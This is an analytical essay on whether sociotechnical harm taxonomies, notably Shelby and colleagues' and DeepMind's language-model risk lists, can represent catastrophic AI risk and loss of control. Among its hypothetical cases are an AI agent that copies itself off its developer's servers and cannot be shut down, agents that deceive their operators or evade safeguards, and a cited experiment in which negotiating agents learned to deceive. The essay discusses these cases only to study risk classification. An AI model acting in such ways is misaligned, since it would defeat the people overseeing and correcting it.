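# Whether categories of sociotechnical harm can represent catastrophic AI risks and loss of control

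## Harm, hazard and capability as ways of describing AI risk

A harm taxonomy sorts the bad effects of artificial intelligence (AI) by the damage they do or by who suffers it. Typical categories include discrimination, loss of privacy and misinformation. Researchers built most of these taxonomies from harms that journalists, academics or people who keep incident records had already reported. Many of these researchers belong to the AI ethics community, which is concerned with justice and with how AI affects people now.

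Others, mostly in the overlapping community of AI safety, worry about larger events, most of which have not happened. An AI system could help someone make a biological weapon. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could deceive the people who run it. People could lose the ability to reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems, which researchers call loss of control. These dangers count as catastrophic risks when they could cause mass casualties or lasting damage to a whole society. Governments and companies have to manage both sorts of problem, and a single scheme for both would be convenient, but people disagree about whether a harm taxonomy can provide one.

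Few people who write about AI harm define harm, whereas safety engineers have had to be stricter. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) complains that there is no agreed list of harms and that writers rarely define the concept precisely. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) makes the same complaint about research on algorithms, where the great majority of articles offer no definition.

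### The vocabulary of safety engineering

ISO/IEC's Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), is a standard reference in which two international standards bodies define terms for people who draft safety standards. In a hypothetical case that illustrates these terms, a parent asks a chatbot how much painkiller to give a feverish child, and the chatbot replies with the adult dose.

| Term | Definition, shortened | In the invented case |
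|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | The child's liver damage |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | A chatbot that gives wrong doses |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | Parents rely on the chatbot at night, with no pharmacist to ask |
| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | The parent gives the adult dose |
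| Risk | The probability of harm combined with its severity | How likely such poisonings are, and how bad |

ISO/IEC says the probability of harm depends on exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The same chatbot, with the same error rate, can therefore carry very different risks depending on how people use it. If hardly anyone asks it about medicines, exposure is low. If parents check the medicine packet before acting on its answer, some of them will catch the mistake. ISO/IEC defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the current values of society, so the engineering term includes a political judgement.

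Hazard and risk are easy to confuse, and the French word *risque* can mean either, according to Electropedia's entry *risk* (2013). Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects that AI researchers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and gives an example that separates hazard from risk. The hazard is a language model whose output encodes bias that disproportionately harms or benefits some groups. Its severity and likelihood can't be worked out from its name, so an assessor grades each separately. The assessor grades the severity "critical", which includes physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood "occasional", which means a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten.

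In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) adopts a different ISO definition from Guide 51's, in which risk is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, with no mention of injury. Guide 51's definition of harm is also narrow by the standards of AI ethics. It excludes an unfair job rejection or a leak of private messages unless somebody's health or property suffers as a result. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety engineers increasingly include some psychological harm. Safety engineers still consider fewer kinds of harm than taxonomists do, but they have better tools for assessing how severe and how likely a harm is.

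### Three framings of one danger

Guide 51 does not define capability, which in AI means something a model can do. A dangerous capability is one that could cause large-scale harm if someone misused or misdirected it. A description of the dosing chatbot can therefore start from a harm, a hazard or a capability.

In a harm-based scheme, the analyst starts by identifying who suffers and how. For example, the entry might be "physical injury" and the victims children. A careful analyst would also ask which children, since a model may answer worse in some languages than in others, and families without a doctor have more reason to consult it.

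An analyst using a hazard-based scheme looks for conditions that could lead to injury, whether or not anyone has been injured. Here, the hazard is that a public chatbot answers questions about doses, nobody checks the answers, and users assume it is an authority.

In a capability-based scheme, the analyst tests how often the model gets doses wrong and whether it detects that the question concerns a child.

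Capability tests are attractive because developers can run them before release, when there is no harm yet to measure. Several of the companies that build the most advanced models have based their extreme-risk frameworks on these tests. These policies demand stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. But Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that capability alone does not determine whether anyone comes to harm. In the case of misinformation, tests on the model can show how likely it is to produce falsehoods, but whether these mislead anyone depends on who uses the system, in what setting, and whether the application clearly marks synthetic content. The effect on public knowledge depends on norms and on institutions such as fact-checkers. They therefore want evaluators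 to work at three layers, covering the model's capability, its interaction with people, and its effect on wider systems. For the dosing chatbot, these layers correspond to the error rate, the parents' readiness to believe the answer, and the supply of pharmacists and telephone helplines.

The word "capability" also fits the chatbot awkwardly, because the chatbot is dangerous for its inability to get doses right. Chin separates risks of competence, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, from risks of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Capability evaluations suit risks of competence, especially AI help with weapons, because a model that helps an attacker is working well. For such cases, Chin treats the capability as the hazard because the same biological skill can serve medical research or a weapon. The pathway then runs from a model with the capability,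 through the release of a chemical or biological agent, to mass injury and death. The capability and hazard framings coincide here, and a harm taxonomy covers the injuries and deaths at the end of the pathway.

Published schemes often mix the framings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts deception, power seeking and autonomous replication (an AI system making working copies of itself) under dangerous capabilities, biological risk under misuse, and mass unemployment under systemic risks. The list therefore includes both things a system might do, such as autonomous replication, and harms people would suffer, such as mass unemployment. Such a list can still be useful, but its entries are not alternatives of the same kind, and one may well cause another.

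### Harm, wrong and the loss of control

Loss of control is hard to place on such a list because it is unclear whether it counts as a harm or a hazard. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg gives a helpful account of harm as an invaded interest. A person has an interest in something if they gain or lose depending on its condition. Some of these are "welfare interests", in things people need whatever else they want, such as health and enough money. Harm is usually defined more briefly as a setback to interests, and according to Diberardino and colleagues, most writers on algorithmic harm who define the term rely on this version.

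To wrong someone is to treat them unjustly, in a way that is morally indefensible. Diberardino and colleagues show that harms and wrongs can each occur without the other. Software that justifiably selects an employee for a layoff harms the employee without wronging them. A hiring algorithm that rejects a qualified applicant for belonging to a protected group wrongs the applicant, but may not harm them if they disliked the company, would have turned the job down and have happily gone elsewhere. Harms and wrongs often coincide, as they did when a large hospital system used commercial software to assign extra care. The software used the cost of care as a measure of how ill patients were, which biased it against Black patients.

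This explains some of the friction between harm taxonomies and engineers' risk scores. The rejected applicant would score zero on any scale of injury, but plainly belongs in a taxonomy whose compilers care about justice. The distinction also matters for AI systems that act outside anyone's control. Feinberg allows that an earthquake harms people in the ordinary sense, though only human beings can "invade" an interest. Diberardino and colleagues add that an earthquake cannot wrong anyone, while shoddy construction can be a wrong as well as a harm. Similarly, an uncontrolled AI system might harm people without itself wronging them, in which case the wrong would lie with the people who built or released it.

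*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) reports two views on whether loss of control is itself a harm. The more common view is that it is a hazardous state. If people's well-being depends on a system that nobody controls, they may be injured, and the injury is the harm. The other view, which the paper attributes to Francesca Gomez, is that losing control of an AI is a psychological harm that needs preventing whatever the other consequences. This seems a weak basis for calling loss of control a harm, since people who do not know they have lost control feel no distress about it.

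Political philosophy offers a possible reason to count loss of control as a harm in itself. *Digital Domination* (2025) draws on the republican theory of liberty, on which people are unfree whenever a stronger party can interfere with their lives at its own discretion and without accountability, even if it never does so. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) similarly argues that some objections to power exercised through AI hold even when the power serves noble ends, because they are objections to anyone exercising it at all. If these arguments extend to AI systems that nobody controls, then even a benevolent system would set back, in Feinberg's terms, people's interest in governing the things they depend on.

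Whether loss of control is a harm or a hazard depends largely on what people have lost control of. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They distinguish losing control of AI systems from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable supply of food, and observe that writers often imply that one leads to the other without explaining how. An operator who cannot stop a stray program for an hour has lost control of an AI system and perhaps of nothing else, and "hazard" describes that well enough. A society that can no longer secure its food has suffered a harm on almost any definition. A taxonomy that treats loss of control as a harm needs an entry for it and some way to describe how much control people have lost. If the taxonomy treats it as a hazard, it belongs among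 the causes, and the entries for death, injury and economic loss might be enough.

### Two meanings of "sociotechnical"

Many harm taxonomies are labelled "sociotechnical", a word with two histories. In social studies of technology, researchers use it to draw attention to power and inequality. Diberardino and colleagues give the example of a system that relies on zip codes. Because the racial make-up of American neighbourhoods results from a long history of oppression, such a system can discriminate by race without handling any data on race. Nobody would discover this by examining the code alone. In this tradition, a sociotechnical harm arises from a technical system together with the people, institutions and power relations around it.

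Safety engineers came to the word "hazard" through the study of accidents. According to Weidinger and colleagues, engineers used to assess how each component might fail on its own, then combine those assessments to judge the whole system. This method fails when people and software interact freely. Barrett and colleagues use an alternative developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which models people, machines and organisations together as a control structure. A controller issues commands, sensors provide feedback, and safety constraints set the limits of acceptable operation. Accidents happen when the system fails to enforce those constraints, which is possible even if every component behaves as intended.

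A sociologist studying the dosing chatbot might ask why some families have nobody better to consult. A safety engineer might ask whether reports of wrong doses ever reach someone who can change the model. Weidinger and colleagues draw on both traditions, and no analyst in either would judge the model in isolation. Loss of control, in the engineers' sense, is already part of sociotechnical analysis, because Leveson's method explains accidents in general as losses of control. It is uncertain how far this reasoning extends, and Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would apply to AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence.

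### Three questions to put to a scheme

The simplest test of a classification scheme is whether it has a category for a given risk. This is also the easiest test to pass, because a category as broad as "physical harm" covers both minor injuries and pandemics.

A harder question is whether the scheme can distinguish a catastrophe from a minor event. Severity in the strict sense is how bad a harm is for those it affects. Breadth is how many people it affects, and irreversibility means that nobody can undo it. Product-safety officials grade the severity of injuries partly by whether the victim can recover. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, describes European guidelines with four categories, from injuries that need only first aid to lasting damage to health or death. A scale like that puts a single death in the top category, so it cannot rank a million deaths any higher.

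Multiplying probability by severity does not solve the problem. A hazard that kills one person every year and a hazard with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing a million people both average one death a year, though few people would regard them as the same risk. The calculation also fails for existential catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of such a catastrophe, its severity would appear to be infinite. They turn to a principle from British safety regulation, that a risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. This allows the owner of a risk to stop reducing it once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

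Researchers also disagree about how much harm counts as a catastrophe. Chin uses a definition that mentions several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, while Feakins and colleagues quote one that starts at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a designer's mistake in specifying a system's goal becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides that.

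The last test of the scheme is whether it guides measurement and action. Khlaaf criticizes attempts to collect every possible harm of AI models because they give no probabilities, do not show how the harms apply to a particular system, and do not explain how to find them. To reduce a risk, ISO/IEC prescribe changing the design first, then adding guards, and only then relying on information for users. For the dosing chatbot, that might mean a model that asks for the child's weight before it answers, then a filter that blocks doses above a safe limit, then a printed warning. An analyst who had written down only "physical injury" could not work out any of these measures from it.

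## Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of sociotechnical harms

In 2022, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, a team mostly from Google, tried to gather the scattered academic writing on algorithmic harm into a single list. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2023) sorts the harms described in 172 papers and reports into five types. It is meant mainly for practitioners who know little about harm and want a manageable set of categories to consider while building a product. The categories cover harms to people and societies but not what a model can do, so the taxonomy is a good test of whether harm categories alone can represent catastrophic risks.

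### The five types

| Type | What goes wrong | Sub-types | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reflects unjust beliefs about social groups | Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing or alienating a group; denying people the chance to identify themselves; treating social categories as natural | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of Black women |
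| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalized groups | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Advertisers target housing adverts by race, so some people see fewer homes |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups than for others | Alienation; increased labour; loss of service or benefit | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
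| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of self | Loss of agency or control; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violation | A woman leaves a controlling partner and later finds that a second person is connected to her car through its app |
| Social system (or societal) | Systems destabilize institutions or deepen inequality, often indirectly | Information, cultural, political and civic, macro socio-economic, and environmental harms | Bots give the illusion of mass agreement and sway votes |

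A few of the sub-types need explanation. "Treating social categories as natural" covers software that infers a person's gender from the shape of their face. Alienation appears under two types. As a representational harm, it occurs when a system ignores why membership of a group matters to a picture, for instance by missing an injustice the group has suffered. As a quality-of-service harm, it is the frustration of someone who has to change how they speak before a voice assistant recognizes their words. Shelby and colleagues accept such overlaps and found more than one type of harm in about 80% of the papers.

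The types differ a lot in breadth. When the team first labelled the harms in the literature, it used 14 labels for representational harm, 11 for allocative harm and 10 for quality-of-service harm, three terms that machine learning researchers had already settled on. The other 134 labels went into the interpersonal and societal types, which the team developed only while sorting. Physical, violent or very large-scale harms therefore fall into one of these two broad types. They include vehicle collisions, weapons of war and stock-market "flash crashes", each mentioned only in passing.

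### How the literature became a list

The researchers began in February 2022 by searching the ACM Guide to Computing Literature, a large database of computing research, for eight phrases. Five were the word "harm" preceded by "algorithmic", "sociotechnical", "AI", "data" or "ML" (machine learning), and a sixth was "harm(s) taxonomy". They added "representational harm" and "allocative harm" because those two ideas had dominated the machine learning literature on harm since 2017.

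All of these phrases contain the word "harm". People who write about AI catastrophes more often use words such as "risk", "misuse", "safety" and "alignment" (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), so the search would find their papers only by chance. It had separate terms for allocative and representational harm but none for "catastrophic risk" or "loss of control". The search therefore probably missed much of the literature on catastrophes that have not happened.

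The search returned 118 papers, or 85 without duplicates. The team then followed up citations in those papers and looked through the output of professional bodies and non-profit organisations, along with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures. This added another 125 items. The citations led into sociology, among other fields, but researchers mostly cite work close to their own, so following citations from papers on unfair algorithms is unlikely to lead to papers on engineered pandemics. The incident database could not fill this gap because it covers only failures that have already happened.

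Next the team removed 38 items that lacked a full text or did not discuss both algorithmic technology and its harms, which left 172. These criteria did not require a harm to have happened, so forecasts could be included if they appeared in literature that the search covered. For example, the paper illustrates economic loss with a warning that language models may undercut artists by capitalizing on their ideas. Shelby and colleagues also knew of work classifying malicious uses of AI, which they cite in their background section. The taxonomy tilts towards documented harms more because of which researchers the team chose to read than because of a rule about evidence.

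Two researchers then went through the papers independently and created a new label, or "code", for each new kind of harm they found. They stopped looking for more papers once additional ones yielded no new themes, a point that qualitative researchers call saturation. They finished in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. Saturation is a reasonable sign that a team has learned what a given literature contains, but it doesn't show what other literatures contain. For example, more papers on biased hiring software would not have led the researchers to add a code for an AI agent that escapes its developer.

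The last step was to merge codes, such as "physical injury" and "physical harm". When the team had several terms to choose from, it chose one broad enough to cover the others, based partly on how often the literature cited it. This gives practitioners names they may already know, but it hides less common ideas inside more common ones. The finished taxonomy has no separate sub-type for physical harm, which it includes in "diminished health and well-being" along with emotional distress and damage to reputation.

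A harm that few works described could still keep its own sub-type when the team merged harms. Only one work in the collection described alienation in the representational sense, but it has a sub-type because the team adopted an existing classification of harms from image-tagging software that included it. An existing list of catastrophic risks could have entered the taxonomy in the same way if the team had found one and thought it relevant.

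### Harm as lived experience

Diberardino and colleagues complained that most writers on algorithmic harm never define harm. Shelby and colleagues do define it, as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's deployment and operation in the world. This definition is broader than the safety engineers', since it covers a humiliating search result. It also implies that the people affected are best placed to say what went wrong.

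The definition fits poorly with events that come before deployment. A developer might lose control of a model during internal testing, or thieves might copy an unreleased model. In either case, nobody outside the company has experienced anything yet, and it is unclear whether internal use counts as deployment. The definition also fits poorly with near misses, in which an agent evades its safeguards and engineers catch it in time. It would be odd to call a near miss a harm, but safety engineers study near misses closely to learn where the next accident may come from. Mass death is also hard to fit because the definition depends on adverse experiences. The injured and the bereaved can report theirs, but the dead cannot, and nobody could report a catastrophe that left no survivors.

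Shelby and colleagues do not apply their own definition strictly. Their environmental harms include the energy cost of training a model, and their socio-economic harms include the exploitation of people who prepare data, both of which can occur before anyone deploys the model. They also want practitioners to anticipate harms from products that do not yet have users or even a prototype. A practitioner could therefore use the taxonomy to think about a catastrophe that has not happened. But no one has experienced that catastrophe, and without people's accounts of it, the taxonomy offers no way to judge how likely or how bad it would be.

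### Placing two catastrophes

Suppose a small group follows an AI system's advice to make and release a pathogen, and 200,000 people die. Several entries in the taxonomy fit this case. Diminished health and well-being includes physical harm, so it covers the deaths. Technology-facilitated violence also fits as worded, because it applies whenever a system's features enable someone to use it for violence. If the government stopped functioning, that would be a political and civic harm, and the loss of jobs and trade would be a macro socio-economic harm.

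The taxonomy would even improve on a plain count of deaths from a disease outbreak. An analyst working through its types of harm would ask who gets the vaccine if an algorithm rations it, whether diagnostic software works equally well for all patients, and whether recommendation systems spread rumours that blame an ethnic minority for the outbreak. Planners who think only about the pathogen could easily miss these questions.

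Other categories fit less well. The literature behind technology-facilitated violence deals with stalking, sexual coercion and online harassment. The paper illustrates diminished well-being with a person who kept receiving adverts for maternity clothes after a miscarriage. That is real suffering, but an analyst who enters 200,000 deaths under the same heading cannot record the difference in scale. The analyst also cannot record that the attackers acted deliberately, that the model supplied a skill they lacked, or that a safeguard failed.

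In a second case, an AI agent copies itself from its developer's servers to rented computers and keeps working, and nobody can shut it down. Shelby and colleagues use "loss of agency or control" to mean a loss of individual users' autonomy, as when a photo app showed someone a picture of their dead mother and left them distracted at work. The category therefore doesn't cover operators losing control of an AI agent.

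The two meanings have something in common. Shelby and colleagues note that profiling does more damage when people cannot contest or remedy an algorithm's decisions, and an agent that nobody can correct is an extreme case of this. If such agents came to run much of public life, the category of political and civic harm would fit well, because it includes depriving people of their proper share of political power. The flash crash is perhaps the taxonomy's closest example of machines acting too fast for the people in charge to control them.

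But these entries all describe consequences, so the taxonomy has no place for the agent when it has escaped but not yet hurt anyone. Deception is also hard to classify, because information harms cover falsehoods that circulate among the public, not lies an agent tells only to its developer. These omissions are consistent if loss of control is a hazard, since the taxonomy does not list hazards of any kind. But then anyone who wants to catch the agent before it does damage needs a separate list of hazards.

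Shelby and colleagues say that they offer no guidance on how to identify, evaluate or control harms, and that it would be a mistake to use the taxonomy alone to quantify how much harm a system may do. They expect organisations to combine it with their existing assessment processes. The taxonomy does not separate a pandemic from an upsetting advert, which limits what others can use it for but is hardly a defect given what Shelby and colleagues set out to make.

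### The case for documented harms

There are good reasons to start from harms that people have reported. A documented harm has a victim, a system and usually an organisation that ran it, so a court, regulator or journalist has someone to question. A forecast of catastrophe has no claimant and often no particular defendant, so a company can sincerely endorse it without compensating anyone. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) observes that people with power over algorithmic systems often fail to deal with the harms adequately and rarely consult those whom the systems have hurt. Shelby and colleagues tried to give priority to the accounts of marginalized communities, and a taxonomy that does so works against that habit.

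Testimony also reveals problems that experts would not have guessed. Engineers usually score automatic captions by the proportion of wrong words, but deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers find missing punctuation more of a hindrance than spelling mistakes, so captions can score well and still be tiring to follow. Forecasts also depend heavily on who makes them, and Shelby and colleagues hope that a list drawn from many studies will reduce reliance on the assumptions of whoever sits at the "decision-making table".

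Shelby and colleagues' own caveats weaken this case somewhat. The literature they collected is mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and it leaves out much of the advocacy by affected communities. The people they most wanted to hear from may therefore describe harm in terms that scholars do not use. They also acknowledge that a structured list makes analysis more systematic but can narrow its users' imagination and draw attention away from harms it does not contain. A product team that has worked through all twenty sub-types may well think it has finished. The problem is worse for catastrophic risks, because the literature search mostly missed them and nothing in the resulting checklist would prompt a team to consider them.

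### Can a frame reveal its own gaps?

In *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability*, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2025) applied the taxonomy to 76 publications on AI and disability from 2019 to 2023. They identified 175 instances of harm, which they grouped into 48 themes, and found examples of every sub-type except environmental harm. They reasoned that this harm was relevant too, because training AI systems contributes to climate change, which is likely to hit disabled people especially hard. The taxonomy broadened their thinking by prompting them to consider a harm that nobody in their sample had raised, but only because it already had a category for that harm.

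They also found three patterns that the original taxonomy lacked. Blind people often have to depend on automatic image descriptions that they cannot check. Institutions may adopt assistive technology too early to save money, for instance by replacing a sign language interpreter with poor translation software. And AI systems can lend authority to the "medical model", which treats disability as a defect to be repaired. In an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri (2024) explain that they created a new sub-category when a pattern did not fit. They also recorded whether each harm came from a real system, a research prototype or a theoretical scenario. Coders who wanted to include catastrophes could do the same to keep forecasts separate from documented harms.

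The new patterns are modest extensions, however. Wang and colleagues placed all three within the existing five types, though their 2025 paper lists the inability to check output under quality-of-service harm in the introduction and under interpersonal harm in the results. One researcher did the coding, and the team did not seek agreement between coders, which they defend as appropriate to interpretive work. Their main search required the word "harm" or "bias", much as the original search had. They also favoured venues that publish studies of individual users, and they acknowledge that this tilts the results towards harms that individuals can report. They searched roughly the same kind of literature as Shelby and colleagues, and the harms they added are roughly the same kind as those already in the taxonomy.

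Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues published a much larger comparison the same year, *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025). They examined about 460,000 model cards, the pages on which developers describe the AI models they share on the website Hugging Face. Some 64,000 had a section on risks, but about 85% of those sections contained nothing of substance, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The rest contained 37,401 mentions of risk. The team compared these with 967 risks that researchers had named in 43 published frameworks collected in the MIT Risk Repository, and with 869 real cases from the AI Incident Database. They used a language model to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories.

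| Category | Developers' risks | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
| Socio-economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37%, compared with 24%). Malicious use made up a smaller share of both developers' and researchers' mentions than of incidents, where fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15%. This supports the argument for using documented evidence, since experts who relied on their own imagination underrated malicious use even though it was already common.

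The comparison also shows the limits of such evidence. Rao and colleagues regard the researchers' interest in socio-economic harm as forward-looking, because slow, diffuse damage takes longer to appear and is harder to trace, so newspapers report it less. Catastrophes are a more extreme case. The category for technical failures has a subdivision for AI systems that pursue their own goals, which accounts for less than 1% of both developers' risks and incidents. Almost everything else in the category is ordinary malfunction, such as a warehouse robot bursting a can of bear spray and injuring workers. The subdivision's share of incidents is a fair measure of how often the press had reported such behaviour by January 2025, but not of the danger, since an event that has never happened makes up 0% of incidents however bad it would be. Someone who used these records to choose a taxonomy's categories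 by frequency would have no reason to include one for AI systems that pursue their own goals.

Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks using an older taxonomy from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The taxonomy has no category for technical failures, and they told the language model to choose one of its six categories, with no option for "none of these". The model put risks that did not clearly fit anywhere under "representation and toxicity", which grew to more than 62% of the total. That figure alone would suggest that developers worry overwhelmingly about offensive and discriminatory output. The team could see the gap because they had also sorted the same risks with the repository's categories, where the corresponding figure was 44%.

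Coding with an existing frame can therefore reveal what the frame lacks if coders may add categories, or if they apply a second frame to the same material. In both studies the missing harm was already in the sources, so the coders only had to notice that it did not fit. An AI-assisted pandemic was unlikely to appear in papers about captions and wheelchairs, or in a record of past incidents. A fairer test of Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy would be to code a sample of papers on AI catastrophe with it, let the coders add whole types as well as sub-types, and count how often they needed to.

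## DeepMind's taxonomy of language model risks, 2021 to 2023

Shelby and colleagues compiled their taxonomy from harms that others had written about. The year before they started, researchers at DeepMind had both covered known harms and tried to predict ones that nobody had seen yet. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) lists 21 risks from language models, which produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The researchers finished the work in summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release.

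They also drew on fields including AI safety, AI ethics, linguistics, and race and gender studies, and they added risks from their own experience. So if this list omits catastrophes, it can't be because the search terms failed to find them.

### Observed and anticipated risks

The team marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". For observed risks, which are well documented, it advised developers to find a remedy and test the model against a standard of acceptability. For anticipated risks, it called for further analysis to establish how likely they are and in what circumstances they matter.

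| Risk area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive speech from its training data | 4 | 0 |
| Information hazards | The model reveals private or sensitive information that it has memorized or can infer | 1 | 2 |
| Misinformation harms | The model gives false or poor information | 3 | 0 |
| Malicious uses | People deliberately use the model to cause harm | 0 | 4 |
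| Human-computer interaction harms | People trust a chatbot too much or treat it as human | 1 | 2 |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | Wide use of the technology consumes energy, affects jobs and benefits some groups more than others | 2 | 2 |

The taxonomy classed a risk as "observed" if researchers had seen the behaviour in a language model, whether or not anyone had suffered. Some cases did have victims. The chatbot Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data, which led to a class action against its developer. But the main example of dangerous medical advice is a test in which medical practitioners asked a chatbot whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide, and it said yes. This standard suits catastrophic risks better than Shelby and colleagues' "adverse lived experiences", because engineers can observe dangerous behaviour in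 a test before it hurts anyone.

The team could also be slow to classify a risk as observed. It listed disinformation as anticipated, although a student had already used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to write a fake blog post that reached the top of a popular news site. Few readers noticed it was fake. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a revised version of the report, classifies disinformation as observed and predicts that more of the anticipated risks will be observed too.

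### The limit of several years

A risk could therefore enter the list without having materialized, but the team limited how far ahead it looked. In their section on limitations, Weidinger and colleagues exclude risks that depend on "capabilities that are several years in the future", for example because they are "several step changes beyond the state-of-the-art". They also exclude risks that depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human intelligence, and cite a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For some longer-term risks, they refer readers to the literature on AI safety and existential risk. Zac Kenton, a co-author of the taxonomy, was lead author of one of the works cited there, so the team knew this literature and chose to leave those risks to it.

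Ten of the 21 risks were only anticipated, so a lack of evidence alone can't explain why loss of control was left off the list. The deciding factor was a forecast of when models would be capable enough to pose that risk. In the limitations section, the team doesn't specify how many years "several" means or how it estimated them.

A limit like this is defensible. The team wanted to help developers act on risks, and in 2021 developers could test a language model for toxic output but had no capable agent to test for evasion of human control. The team also called the taxonomy a starting point that would need updating. But the limit is sound only if the forecast behind it is accurate, and that forecast can't be checked.

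The taxonomy also excludes risks from training a language model and risks that depend on a specific application, and covers only those from operating the model. A model that resisted correction during training would have been out of scope even if one had existed in 2021.

### Code for weapons, and a narrow sense of control

One possible route to a catastrophe still fell within the limit. The malicious uses include help with writing code for "cyber attacks, weapons, or malicious use". The team illustrated this with an invented example in which a model is asked for a virus to hack the authority that runs the Panama Canal and supplies working or nearly working code. A successful attack like this could disrupt trade in many countries.

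The evidence for this entry was modest. The creators of a coding assistant based on GPT-3 had suggested that such tools might make it cheaper to write malware that changes its features to evade detection. Weidinger and colleagues thought that later tools might write simple programs with less and less human help, and that people might use them to create code for autonomous weapons. The entry therefore covers software, not biological or chemical weapons. In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues renamed the entry "cyber security threats" and dropped the mention of weapons.

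The taxonomy also has no scale of severity. Malicious uses include both the attack on the canal and, under fraud and manipulation, students cheating in exams. An analyst could use the taxonomy to record that both are deliberate, but not that the attack is far worse.

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues discuss control mainly as something that individual users give up. They warn that people who see a chatbot as human may trust it "blindly" and so yield "effective control". They add that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more hazardous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more heavily and its remaining mistakes will do more damage. This is a good point about capable systems in general, and it would apply to a government ministry relying on a model as much as to a person asking for advice.

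The taxonomy also cites a 2017 experiment in which two AI agents negotiated in ordinary language and learned to deceive without being designed to. It uses this as evidence that chatbots might learn to manipulate customers, for instance into giving away private information. A safety researcher could use the same result as early evidence that agents might deceive the people who run them. The team could have used the experiment to support an entry on deceptive agents, but classified it by its effect on the user.

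### What the 2023 list admits

Two years later, in the paper that introduced the three layers of evaluation, Weidinger and colleagues revised the list to cover systems that generate images, audio and video as well as text. They presented it as a synthesis of earlier taxonomies, and their sources included DeepMind's own work on extreme risks. They now defined an "emerging" risk as one that researchers could anticipate from the "foreseeable capabilities" of generative AI, without specifying a number of years.

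The new list again has six areas and 21 entries. This time the team marked the examples, rather than the risks, as real or hypothetical, so one entry can include both. Influence campaigns, fraud and the manipulation of users, all anticipated in 2021, now had real examples. The list comes closest to describing catastrophe or loss of control in three places.

| Where it appears | Wording | Example given |
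|---|---|---|
| "Dissemination of dangerous information", under information and safety harms | "hazardous or sensitive information that could pose a security threat" | Information on how to create a novel biohazard |
| "Security threats", under malicious use | "cyber attacks, weapon development, and security breaches" | Code to hack into government systems |
| Summary definition of human autonomy and integrity harms | "circumventing meaningful human control" | A trusted AI system nudges someone into unsafe behaviour |

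The first two entries could include mass casualties, though neither definition mentions deaths or scale, and both examples are hypothetical. The wording that makes the third look like loss of control appears only in the summary. In the detailed list, this area consists of manipulation, overreliance, exploiting people's work or data, and using someone's likeness without consent. None of these describes an AI system that its operators cannot stop, and the example in the summary is about one person's control over their own choices. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) restated the definition in terms of human agency, self-determination and psychological vulnerabilities, and left out control.

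The 2023 list has no measure of severity either, and a discrepancy in its examples shows how easily the scale of a harm can be misstated. The summary describes a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which news outlets repeated and which briefly lowered US stock prices. The detailed list cites the same source for a synthetic video of a nuclear explosion that prompted mass panic, and marks this as a real event. Someone would probably have noticed the discrepancy if the team had needed to record the number of people affected.

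### What evaluators were measuring

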